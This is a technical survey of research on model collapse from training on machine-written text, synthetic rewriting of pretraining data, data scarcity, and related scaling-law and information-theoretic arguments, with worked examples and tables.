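Developers can also reward variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that favours answers both good and rare, and another that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Both methods address the cause more directly than a prompt does, but more novelty may bring more errors. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues suppressed small parts that contributed to creative writing in two models (*Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, 2026). The models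 then scored lower on creativity but answered more factual questions correctly. They had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether larger models have the same trade-off.

### One scaling law or several

As models grow, quality can rise while variety falls, and the chance that an answer is both good and new can still follow a power law. Suppose the chance that an answer is good grows with model size N as N^a, and the chance that a good answer is also new falls as N^−b. The chance that an answer is both is then proportional to N^(a−b).

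The share of answers that are both good and new can't rise forever, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Once nearly all answers are good, quality has little room to improve, but repetition can keep increasing. For example, suppose four successively larger models give good answers 10%, 40%, 80% and 95% of the time, and 90%, 70%, 50% and 35% of those good answers are new. The share of all answers that are both good and new is then 9%, 28%, 40% and 33%. A curve fitted to the first three models would not predict the drop from 40% to 33%.

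The best model also depends on how many answers someone wants. The expected number of different good answers in k attempts is

Σ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k)

where the sum runs over all good answers and pᵢ is the chance of getting answer i in one attempt. With one attempt, this is just the chance of a good answer, and variety makes no difference. With a hundred attempts, it can matter more than a small gain in quality. The same family of models could therefore improve with size at k = 1 and get worse at k = 100, which is the pattern in the molecule experiment.

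A scaling law for creativity would therefore have to fix k, the temperature, the prompt and the tuning method. It would have to fix the tuning method because, in the games played by the Llama models, the effect of size reversed when that method changed. The six Qwen models in *CreativeBench* come closest to a suitable series, but their novelty score measures distance from a reference program, so it doesn't measure how many different working programs each model would write in a hundred attempts.

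## How training on unchecked model output degrades models

A model trained on an older model's stories inherits the older model's loss of variety and then loses more. Researchers call this decline over generations model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early stage, in which models lose rare content, from a late stage, in which their output barely resembles the original data and often hardly varies. The paper studies indiscriminate training on model output, where nobody checks or selects the text. Creative work can suffer badly even in the early stage, because original ideas are rare almost by definition.

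### How rare content disappears

A simple model might read 1,000 sentences, count how often each kind occurs, and write 1,000 new ones at random, using those rates as probabilities. A second model learns from the new sentences, a third learns from the second model's sentences, and so on. If a kind of sentence has probability q, the chance that it is missing from a sample of M sentences is (1 − q)^M. With M = 1,000, this is almost zero for a kind that makes up 1% of the text, 37% for one at 0.1% and 90% for one at 0.01%. Once a kind is missing from a sample, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it never comes back.

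Common content eventually disappears too. In the earlier example of five metaphors for time, two people's answers differ 73% of the time. If each model learns from M answers by the one before it, the chance that two answers differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/M each generation. With 100 answers per generation, it falls to an average of 27% after 100 generations. Shumailov and colleagues show that a process like this always ends with only one answer left, and that each answer's chance of being the last one left equals its original share. The river, which started at 40%, would have a 40% chance of being the last one left.

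The same thing happens with numbers. Suppose the original data follow a bell curve, and each generation fits a new bell curve to 100 numbers drawn from the last one. Maximum likelihood, a standard fitting method, picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. This variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because that mean lies in the middle of the sample, the squared distances are slightly smaller than those from the true mean, and the estimate is on average 1% too low. After n generations, the expected variance is

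0.99^n × the original variance

which leaves about 37% after 100 generations. With 10,000 numbers per generation, 99% would be left.

Correcting the 1% bias keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the actual variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average stays constant only because a few runs reach very large variances while the variance of most runs shrinks. With 100 numbers per generation, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations with the correction, and 13% without it.

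*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves that simple models of this kind collapse unless the data grow fast enough or earlier data stay in the training set. For example, if the sample size starts at 100 and doubles every generation, the expected variance falls by at most about 2% in total.

A language model that learns from trillions of tokens should therefore lose little common content through sampling alone. Shumailov and colleagues list two other sources of error, which don't go away with more data. The model may be unable to represent the true distribution, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. The training procedure may also fail to find the best fit.

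The way people generate the text can do far more damage. If each generation of models produces training data at a temperature of 0.5, the share of river metaphors rises from 40% to 98% in three generations, even with unlimited data and perfect models.

### Nine generations of Wikipedia text

To test language models, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. They then prompted it with each 64-token block of the training text and had it generate the next 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They repeated the process through the ninth generation.

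When they kept none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, which adds about 0.5 to 0.6 nats to the loss. When they included a random 10% of the original text in every generation, performance got only slightly worse. (The models in that version also went through their data ten times instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.)

Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but relevant paragraph about architecture, while the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models wrote more text that the first model gave a high probability, as one would expect if rare content was disappearing. But they also wrote some text that the first model would never have produced, so new errors were also building up.

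The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations instead of sampling according to the model's probabilities, so some narrowing was likely. They suspected that repeated phrases caused the collapse and tried penalising repetition, but this doubled the perplexity. However, every prompt came from a real article, so even the version without original training text had some contact with human writing. The experiment shows that collapse can happen within a few generations in a small model, but the rate depends heavily on these choices.

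### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected to the assumption that each generation of data replaces the last. Older web pages usually stay online when someone posts machine-written text. The researchers trained small models (9 to 125 million parameters) from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. After each generation, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. The new stories replaced the old ones in one version of the experiment and were added to them in the other.

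With replacement, the loss on the original kind of story rose at every model size, and it rose faster when the models wrote at a low temperature. With accumulation, the loss stayed the same or fell. Some of that benefit could have come simply from having more text, so the researchers also tried replacing the old stories with a larger and larger set of new ones. The models still got worse, but more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so strictly speaking the experiment was about keeping the first generation's data, whoever wrote them.)

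Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. They fit the weights to T real examples, whose outcomes contain random noise with variance σ². The fitted model then produces T new outcomes, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model learns from those. With replacement, the error after n fits is

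n × σ²d/(T − d − 1)

because each new batch moves the weights by a random amount and no real data remain to pull them back.

With accumulation, the second batch makes up half of the data, the third batch a third, and batch i a share of 1/i. The noise in batch i therefore moves the weights only 1/i as far. Squaring this gives its contribution to the error, so the total is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d/(T − d − 1)

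The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many terms it has. If the researchers instead discard the old data but make each new synthetic set larger in proportion to i, batch i adds about 1/i, and the sum grows slowly but without limit.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with larger and larger sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
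| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The numbers are multiples of the first model's error. Accumulation limits the damage, but it doesn't make the synthetic data useful. After 100 generations the training set is 100 times as large, and the error is still 63% higher than with the real examples alone. Training on 100 times as many real examples would have cut the error to about a hundredth of the first model's.

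The result also depends on training each model on all the accumulated data. Developers with a limited computing budget may have to use only part of it, and the original data make up a smaller and smaller share as model output accumulates. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained each generation on a fixed-size subset of the accumulated data, and performance gradually got worse. Accumulation did not fully protect image models either. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that a model of human faces kept producing both men and women but no longer seemed to produce glasses and other accessories. Its error also rose, although much more slowly than when new data replaced the old.

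### Missing facts and the scaling law

A model's output can also change how much later models gain from more data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, study an idealised learner that has to memorise separate facts. It answers a question correctly if its training data contained that fact, and otherwise gets it wrong. Some facts are much more common than others, and the i-th most common one appears with a probability proportional to i^−β. If the learner sees T examples, all drawn from the original data, its error falls as a power law:

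error ∝ T^−(1 − 1/β)

Suppose an older model produces the training data instead, and it only ever mentions the k most common facts. This can happen because its own training set was too small to contain the rest, or because it generates text with a setting that excludes unlikely tokens. The error now has a second term:

error ≈ T^−(1 − 1/β) + k^−(β − 1)

up to constant factors. The second term doesn't depend on T, so more text from the same model eventually stops helping.

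For β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, the facts the older model leaves out account for 2.4% of all questions. The table shows how often the learner is wrong in this example.

| Training examples | Original data | Model output | Model output with 2% original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 million | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 1 billion | 0.09% | 2.4% | 0.35% |

A thousand examples are too few to distinguish the model's output from the original data. With a billion examples, though, the learner trained on model output makes about 26 times as many errors as the one trained on original data. A scaling law fitted to small runs on the model's output would not predict this plateau in errors.

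The last column shows why Dohmatob and colleagues recommend keeping some original data. The error stays near the plateau for a while, then starts to fall again once the original data contain enough of the missing facts. But at a billion examples, the learner does only as well as it would with the 20 million original examples alone, so the 980 million synthetic examples add nothing. The synthetic data are more useful when original data are scarce. At a million examples, the mixture gives an error of 2.3%, compared with 3.5% for the 20,000 original examples alone.

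Collecting only very rare facts doesn't restore the power law either. If someone adds original data about every fact from the 2,000th onwards, those between 1,001 and 2,000 are still missing, which leaves a floor of about 0.7%.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested these ideas by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 2.2 million short passages from Wikipedia. In each generation, the model read the first 96 tokens of a passage and wrote the last 32, and the next model learned from what it wrote. The first generation's text was still useful, but performance improved less with more of it. The second generation's text was much less useful. Mixing in 2% of the original text greatly reduced the damage, and performance plateaued and then recovered roughly as predicted.

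Full recovery is possible only if each question has one right answer. Text can continue in many ways, and a model trained on a mixture of human text and model output learns the mixture's probabilities. As long as the mixture includes model output, those probabilities can never exactly match those of human text, however much data there is.

### A small share of synthetic data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, examine this problem in linear regression. Their real and synthetic examples have the same kinds of inputs, but the synthetic outcomes follow slightly wrong weights. If a share p of the examples is synthetic, the fitted weights end up a fraction p of the way from the right ones to the wrong ones. With n examples in total and n much larger than d, the error is approximately

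σ²d/n + p²c²

where c² is the average squared difference between the real and synthetic outcomes, leaving out the noise. The first term vanishes as the dataset grows, and the second doesn't. The researchers call this strong model collapse, and write that as little as one synthetic example in a thousand can cause it.

The formula supports that claim, but the floor for such a small share is very low. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 10% share gives a floor of 0.01, which equals the ordinary error at 100 examples per weight. A 0.1% share gives a floor of one millionth, which doesn't matter until there are about a million examples per weight. So 0.1% of the data does noticeable harm only if those examples are very wrong or the dataset is enormous.

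The experiment with language models supports the 0.1% figure less strongly than the theory does. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on simple stories, varying the synthetic share from 0.1% to 100%. They report that even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the fall in loss, and they expect the loss eventually to plateau or fall much more slowly.

They also compared models with 12, 18 and 24 layers, all trained on synthetic stories alone. The larger models did better up to about 10 billion tokens, but beyond about 30 billion the smaller ones had lower loss. A larger model can fit the training text more closely, which becomes a disadvantage when the text differs from what people write. Forecasts based on scale rely on the usual benefit of a larger model, which could reverse if the data were bad enough.

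Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result is compatible with this one, although the two appear to conflict. As synthetic data accumulates, its share of the training set approaches 100%, and the outcomes generated by earlier models have about the same error as the first model. The formula for strong model collapse then gives an error floor close to the first model's error, which is consistent with the bound of 1.64 times that error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues emphasised that the error stays bounded, while the other group emphasised that it stops falling.

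The floor also depends on c staying the same as the dataset grows. If better models keep producing the synthetic data, c shrinks and the floor drops. Dohmatob and colleagues tested a version of this, in which each new model replaced the synthetic outcomes with its own predictions before the next round. When half of the data was real, the error again fell as the dataset grew, but the results were consistently worse than those from training on the real half alone.

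Training on all the synthetic examples before the real ones can remove the floor. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) compares this order with shuffling the two kinds together, assuming that the model sees each example once and adjusts its weights a little after each one. Shuffling again leaves a floor proportional to p², because the synthetic examples keep pulling the weights in the wrong direction. When the synthetic examples come first, the model begins the real ones with somewhat wrong weights, but enough real data can correct them. If the synthetic data are good, those weights are closer to the right ones than they would have been without it, and the final model can be better than one trained on the real data alone.

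These are theorems about linear models, and large language models don't always behave this way. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of large-scale training on synthetic text did not necessarily raise the loss. Rephrased human text often helped, while textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch often made performance worse, in ways that resembled model collapse.

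### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit over successive generations of models. They note that other researchers use the term for output that narrows to one or a few kinds, for output that becomes uniform, or for the amplification of flaws introduced by earlier models. *Strong Model Collapse* uses it to mean that larger training sets stop improving performance. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) compares a model's error with that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data, and defines collapse as unlimited growth in the ratio of the first error to the second.

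In the regression example, replacing the data in each generation leads to collapse by any definition based on error. Accumulating the data avoids collapse by the first definition but not by the last. With accumulation, the error after 100 generations is only 1.63 times the first model's, but about 160 times what the same number of real examples would give. The first ratio is relevant to whether models will become useless, and the second to whether model output can replace scarce human text.

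Schaeffer and others reviewed the competing definitions of model collapse in 2025. Citing that review, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that catastrophic increases in loss often result from unrealistic experiments in which new data replace the old. They think the main danger is that models will produce less and less of the unusual content that people produce. A model can stop producing such content with little effect on its average loss, so a bound on the loss gives little assurance that creative variety will be preserved.

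Wu and colleagues also study networks of models that learn from each other's output. A source in the network is stable if it never changes, like a fixed distribution of human data or an old model that nobody updates. Under their assumptions, a group of models that learn only from each other drifts ever further from the truth. Any model that keeps taking a fixed share of its data from such a group, directly or through other models, will also collapse, even if most of its data comes from humans.

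A model can also avoid collapse without training directly on human data. If it learns only from a second model, and that model learns only from stable sources, the first model's error stays bounded. The share of synthetic data is therefore a poor warning sign on its own, because the risk also depends on what the models that generated the data were trained on. But the theorem describes what happens after unlimited rounds of training, and a real developer can stop after a bad round and go back to an earlier model or dataset.

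### Machine-written text on the web

Estimates of how much text machines write differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Dohmatob and colleagues recount in *A Tale of Tails* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that the company's models generated about 100 billion words a day, compared with about 100 trillion from all the people on Earth. The models' output was therefore about 0.1% of the human total, but most of the words in both counts never reach the web. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate by Spennemann that machines had generated roughly 30% of the internet as of 2025. Neither figure measures the share of machine-written text in a training set, because developers remove a lot of web text and add text from other sources.

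That share is difficult to measure directly because good machine-written text looks much like human text. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how contaminated a whole collection is from the variety of its vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much the probabilities that several small models assign to the text differ. Legal documents, medical notes and computer code are naturally repetitive, so a detector can mistake them for machine output. A developer who filters too strictly could therefore remove unusual human writing, the content that model collapse threatens most.

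There is little direct evidence that recent web text has made models worse. Myakala and colleagues fine-tuned models on deliberately contaminated text and found no resulting loss of accuracy. But the experiment was small, and the contamination came from a single generation of models or from handwritten templates. A better test would train identical models on web text from different years, filtered the same way, and compare them on new human writing.

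The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic provide some indirect evidence, since both companies' losses fell faster in 2026, after machine-written text had been spreading across the web for several years. Contamination clearly hasn't stopped progress at the leading companies. We can't tell whether it slowed it, because the companies also improved their methods and chose their training data, and they measured loss on code.

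Text on the web mostly accumulates rather than being replaced. Old pages remain available, people keep writing new ones, and developers can keep their older copies of the web. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that training sets have grown across model generations, from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for Llama 3. A sudden collapse of all language models therefore looks unlikely, but the growing share of machine-generated text could make each new web page less useful for training.

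Jarvis and colleagues argue that languages and communities with little text online face a greater risk. Suppose models add a billion tokens of text to each of two languages, one with a trillion tokens of human text and the other with a billion. The synthetic share would be 0.1% in the first and 50% in the second. If the synthetic text were equally good in both, the floor in the regression formula would be about 250,000 times as high in the second. The synthetic text would probably also be worse in the second, because the models that wrote it were trained on less text in that language.

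## Adding synthetic text to human text

In the collapse experiments, models learned from raw model output. Developers who use synthetic text on purpose usually have a model rewrite web pages or write textbooks, then mix the result with human text. They use synthetic text partly because human text is running short.

### The supply of human text

In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and others at Epoch forecast that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition, and expected training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

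Training sets have kept growing since then. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of up to 40 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 models, and *It's All Training* (2026) lists about 36 trillion for Qwen3. These are the largest published figures, at about an eighth of the estimated stock, but the leading closed developers don't publish theirs. The 10-trillion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues considered would need 216 trillion tokens, or most of the stock.

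A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text again. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained a model with 400 million parameters on the same 0.8 billion tokens of web text over and over. It stopped improving after about 14 passes, when it scored as well as a model trained once on 6.6 billion different tokens, about eight times as much text.

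Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, add a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla equation:

P(1 − R)^s × ((1 − R)D/T − 1)

T is the amount of human text available, D is the number of training tokens, R is the share of those tokens that a model has rewritten, and P and s are fitted constants. The number of passes over the human text is (1 − R)D/T. The penalty is zero up to the end of the first pass, then grows by the same amount with every further pass. The benefit of more training shrinks with each pass, so eventually another pass raises the loss. For a model with 3 billion parameters and 5 billion tokens of text, the loss began to rise after about three passes. The number of useful passes depends on the setup.

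### Rewriting and generation

To rewrite text, a developer gives a model a document and an instruction, and the model returns another version of the document. In an example from Yu and Xiong, a model turns a sentence about the Delphi method, a way of pooling expert opinion, into a question about the method's origin and a short answer. The facts come from the document, so the model needs little knowledge of its own.

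To generate text from scratch, a developer gives a model only a topic, some keywords or an outline, and the model writes something like a textbook chapter. It relies on what it learned in training, including mistakes. Models that rewrite existing text can add mistakes too. When Yu and Xiong had a small model without special training turn documents into questions and answers, only 35% of the results were faithful to the source.

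Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) tested several possible explanations in *BeyondWeb* for why a second version of the same facts would help. They did the work at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. Half of the tokens were web text, and they varied the other half. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks.

| Other half of the training text | Average score |
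|---|---|
| The same web text again | 45.5% |
| Different web text | 46.2% |
| A model's continuations of the web text | 46.2% |
| Summaries of the web text | 46.7% |
| Cosmopedia (generated textbooks, blog posts and stories) | 47.1% |
| Rewrites of the web text | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb, the company's own method | 50.4% |

Rewriting the text the model already had improved scores by 3 points more than adding 10 billion new tokens from the web. The summaries did nearly as well as Cosmopedia, which was generated by a larger model, so part of the value of generated textbooks probably comes from packing more information into each token. Format also matters a little. People mostly use models by asking them questions, but only about 4% of web text is conversational. Raising that share to 50% with human conversations improved scores by 0.9 points.

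In their full-size experiment, Maini and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. It scored 63.7%, compared with 56.6% for the same model trained on RedPajama, a collection of web text, and it reached the RedPajama score 7.7 times faster. This speed-up overstates the value of rewriting, because they had selected good pages to rewrite, while RedPajama is barely filtered. A fairer comparison is with Nemotron-Synth, an existing set of rewrites of good pages. A model trained on a mixture containing Nemotron-Synth scored 61.1%, and Maini and colleagues' model reached that score 2.7 times faster.

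### How much rewritten text to use

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compares mixtures of synthetic and human text using over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model generated the synthetic text, and the researchers measured loss on human text. At least in the larger runs, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds unfiltered web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text.

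Generated textbooks were less useful. A mixture that was one third textbooks began to outperform web text after about 20 billion tokens, while one that was two thirds textbooks continued to perform worse.

A fivefold speed-up lowers the loss only a little, because the loss curve is so flat. In the original Chinchilla formula, five times as much text cuts the data penalty by 36%. For Chinchilla itself, that would be 0.06 nats, about the gap in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher.

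In a finer search over mixtures, the best share of well-written rewrites was about 30% for every size tested. The best share of question-and-answer rewrites fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. The best share of synthetic textbooks was often below 5% in small runs.

Nearly every mixture with synthetic text also had a lower fitted floor, E, than web text alone on the same test text. If E were only the entropy of the test text, changing the training text couldn't lower it, so the fitted E must also include the mismatch between training and test text. Roberts and colleagues account for this by replacing E in their law with a function of R. For general text, this function is lowest for a mixture of human text and rewrites, because adding some rewrites lowers the floor but removing too much human text raises it.

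Their law also charges for the work of rewriting. On top of the usual 6ND operations for training, a rewriter with Nᵣ parameters needs about 2Nᵣ per token to read the source and another 2Nᵣ to write the new version, so the total is

6ND + 4NᵣRD

If a 1.7-billion-parameter model produces the rewrites and they make up 32% of the training text, producing them adds less than 2% to the compute needed to train a 22-billion-parameter model. It would nearly triple the compute needed for a 200-million-parameter model. This helps explain why the best share of rewrites for general text rises with the compute budget, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32% at 10^22.

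To test the forecast, Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model with 10^22 operations, 33 times as many as the largest run in the fit. By the usual estimate, that is enough to train the model on about 75 billion tokens. The loss was within 1.1% of the prediction. Of the four shares of synthetic text they tried at this scale (0, 32%, 50% and 100%), 32% gave the lowest loss, 0.983 bits per byte compared with 1.061 for human text alone.

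Qin and others had projected from an earlier law that paraphrases would stop helping models with more than 7 billion parameters. The 22-billion-parameter run is evidence against that projection, although Qin's law dealt with paraphrases of a fixed collection, whereas this run had all the human text it could use. Roberts and colleagues fitted the new law to only one collection of web text and four styles of rewriting. On a different collection, rewrites still helped, but less. A law of this kind can predict the effect of more rewrites of the same sort, but a better method of rewriting would need a new fit.

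### Learning from a stronger model

If the generator is stronger than the model being trained, the gain from synthetic text may just be knowledge transferred from the generator. This is called distillation, and it can't improve the best models because no stronger model exists to generate their training text.

In all the experiments with existing generators, the generator had an advantage over the model trained on its output. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, it had more than twice as many parameters as the largest such model. Maini and colleagues mostly used generators that were larger than their test model and had been trained on far more text.

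Still, a model's knowledge doesn't seem to determine how well it rewrites text. Maini and colleagues compared four models from different developers. The one with the lowest benchmark scores, OLMo-2-7B, produced the best training data, although the four results were within a point of each other. Llama generators with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters led to scores of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* likewise found that a 70-billion-parameter generator was no better than one with 8 billion, and was worse for some rewrites. If rewriting helped by transferring the generator's knowledge, a much larger generator should have helped more.

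The results for mathematics and code were different. At 10^22 operations, replacing all the human text with rewrites cut the loss on mathematics from 1.33 to 0.80 bits per byte and the loss on code from 1.04 to 0.53. Roberts and colleagues point out that the rewriter had trained on specialised collections of both, while their web text contained lower-quality material. The improvement therefore looks like distillation. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) generated mathematics problems from web documents. As Roberts and colleagues summarise it, the generator had 123 billion parameters, the models trained on its output had 1 to 8 billion, and the gains levelled off at around 300 billion tokens.

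Roberts and colleagues also report that their 22-billion-parameter model beat its rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text. The rewriter had far fewer parameters but used about ten times as much training computation. On six of those ten kinds, the model trained only on human text also beat the rewriter. On the other four, only the model trained with rewrites did, by less than 1%. The result shows that a model can reach a lower loss than the rewriter it learns from, but not that rewriting can take it well past the rewriter.

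*It's All Training* relies most on a teacher model. Its models learn only from synthetic text, nearly 80 billion tokens that other models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The main generators have 12 billion parameters and were trained on examples written by a frontier model. They write questions about a passage, then answer them with reasoning.

A 600-million-parameter model trained on 158 billion tokens, about two passes through its data, came close to Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained on over 200 times as many. It trailed by 4.7 points on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 on open-ended ones. For a controlled comparison, two identical models were trained on human text, one on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents, and then taught to answer questions. They scored 16 to 17 points lower than the first model on multiple-choice questions and 11 to 14 points lower on open-ended ones.

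The gain came with narrow knowledge. The largest model in the series has 13 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion for each token. When asked about subjects in its source articles, it declined to answer 20% of the time, and 82% of its checkable claims were right. On other Wikipedia subjects, it declined 67% of the time, and 62% of its claims were right. A web-trained model with the same number of active parameters declined only 7% of the time on those subjects, and 81% of its claims were right. Text from a good teacher model trains a small model very efficiently, but this experiment gives no evidence that a model can surpass its teacher.

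### Rewriting without a stronger model

Two experiments come closer to self-improvement. In one, Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of human text. For each model, they first trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass over that text. They taught the rewriter to follow instructions using 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model (only 7 million tokens), then had it rewrite the whole collection. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture of human and rewritten text beat the best result from repeating the human text, even when training on the human text stopped at the ideal moment.

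Rewriting helped more as training got longer. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% with a training budget equal to three passes over the original text to 71% with a budget equal to 24. On questions and answers, repeating the original text worked better than adding rewrites for budgets of up to six passes, but on mathematics and code, rewrites helped at every budget.

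In the other experiment, Yu and Xiong trained the rewriter itself to be useful. They started with a model of 1 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to reward rewrites that were well written, faithful to the source and helpful to the model in training. To measure helpfulness directly, they would have had to train on each rewrite and see how much the loss fell on a reference set. They reversed the test instead, training once on the reference set and measuring how much the loss on each rewrite fell. For small training steps the two are about equal, since both are the step size multiplied by the dot product of the same two gradients. (The gradient for a text describes how its loss changes as each parameter changes.)

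Whenever the model stopped improving, the researchers updated the rewriter and produced a new batch. They gave each model a tenth of the human text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. The table shows average scores on nine tests.

| Parameters | Human text | Repetition | With rewrites | Unlimited human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion tokens | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
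| 2 billion | 4 billion | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

Models with rewrites and models with unlimited human text from the web trained on the same number of tokens, from 48 billion for the smallest models to 70 billion for the largest. The two larger models did better with rewrites than with fresh web text, but the result depended on the test. On common-sense questions, the 1.1-billion-parameter model scored 45.9% with rewrites and 40.6% with fresh text. On HellaSwag's scene continuations, it scored 49.2% with rewrites and 52.6% with fresh text. Many of the rewrites were questions and answers, and so was the reference set, which probably helped more on the common-sense questions than on HellaSwag.

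Without the reward for faithfulness, the 400-million-parameter model closed 39% of the gap between repetition and unlimited text, instead of 79%. The reward also kept the rewrites varied. When Yu and Xiong sorted 500 documents into eight groups by meaning, 99% of the trained rewriter's versions stayed in the same group as the original, compared with 42% of the untrained rewriter's.

The 1-billion-parameter rewriter was still an outside model that had read far more than 0.8 billion tokens, so Yu and Xiong also built a rewriter from the 400-million-parameter model that had learned by repetition. With its rewrites, the new model scored 49.8%, only half a point less than with the 1-billion-parameter rewriter. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on a knowledgeable rewriter, although outside models still judged the rewrites for quality and faithfulness.

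### When a rewrite acts like a repeat

These gains might not last as models grow. A small model may learn from an English article and its French translation as if they were unrelated, while a model that is capable in both languages learns much the same thing from both. Kazdan and colleagues tested this by comparing the gradients of 1,000 web documents with those of altered versions, such as translations. In weak models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents. In stronger models, they were clearly more alike.

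Suppose a collection contains n documents that express K different meanings, and ρ is the similarity between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning. By Kazdan and colleagues' approximation, the collection is worth

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

independent documents. If there are ten versions of each meaning, a weak model with ρ = 0.1 gets the value of about five documents from them. A stronger model with ρ = 0.5 gets the value of 1.7. However many versions a developer adds, the value per meaning can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 for the weak model and 2 for the strong one.

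Large collections also contain more near-duplicates than we would expect from small ones. Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for 192 million web documents and measured the distance from each to its nearest neighbour. As the collection grew, this distance shrank along a power law at first, then much faster beyond about 10 million documents. The faster decline began at about a tenth of that size in a synthetic collection of 44 million rewritten documents.

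A developer who tests rewrites on small models could therefore overestimate how well the rewrites will work for a large model. But the evidence that rewrites harm large models is indirect. Kazdan and colleagues couldn't train models large enough to recognise shared meaning, so they tested exact copies on models of 34 to 344 million parameters. The copies harmed the larger of these models much more. Exact copies are the worst case because a model can memorise repeated wording more easily than wording that changes.

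The rewriting experiments don't settle whether rewriting helps less as models grow. In Yu and Xiong's results, rewriting made the human text worth 5.2 times as much as repetition did for the smallest model, 3.7 times for the middle one and 3.4 times for the largest, which fits a decline. But the share of the gap to unlimited text that rewriting closed rose from 79% to 124%. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* projects that larger models will tolerate less rewritten text when the total amount of text is fixed. The 22-billion-parameter run did benefit from rewrites, but it had plenty of human text and took only a third of its tokens from the rewriter. Nobody has published the most relevant test, a comparison of rewriting with repetition on a fixed collection for models with at least 22 billion parameters.

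### Can processing text add information?

There is a general argument that rewriting shouldn't work at all. Let X be some fact about the world, Y a text about it, and Z a rewrite made from Y alone. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which reading Y reduces uncertainty about X. The data-processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

To see why, split the information that Y and Z together give about X in two ways:

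I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The second term on the left is the information about X that Z adds for someone who already has Y. It is zero, because whoever wrote Z used only Y and perhaps some random choices unrelated to X. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't be larger than I(X; Y).

For example, suppose a new drug helps 41 of 100 patients in a trial. The true success rate is uncertain by about 5 percentage points in either direction. If a model wrote a thousand accounts of the trial, reading them all would not reduce that uncertainty, and someone who mistook them for reports of a thousand separate trials would be far too confident.

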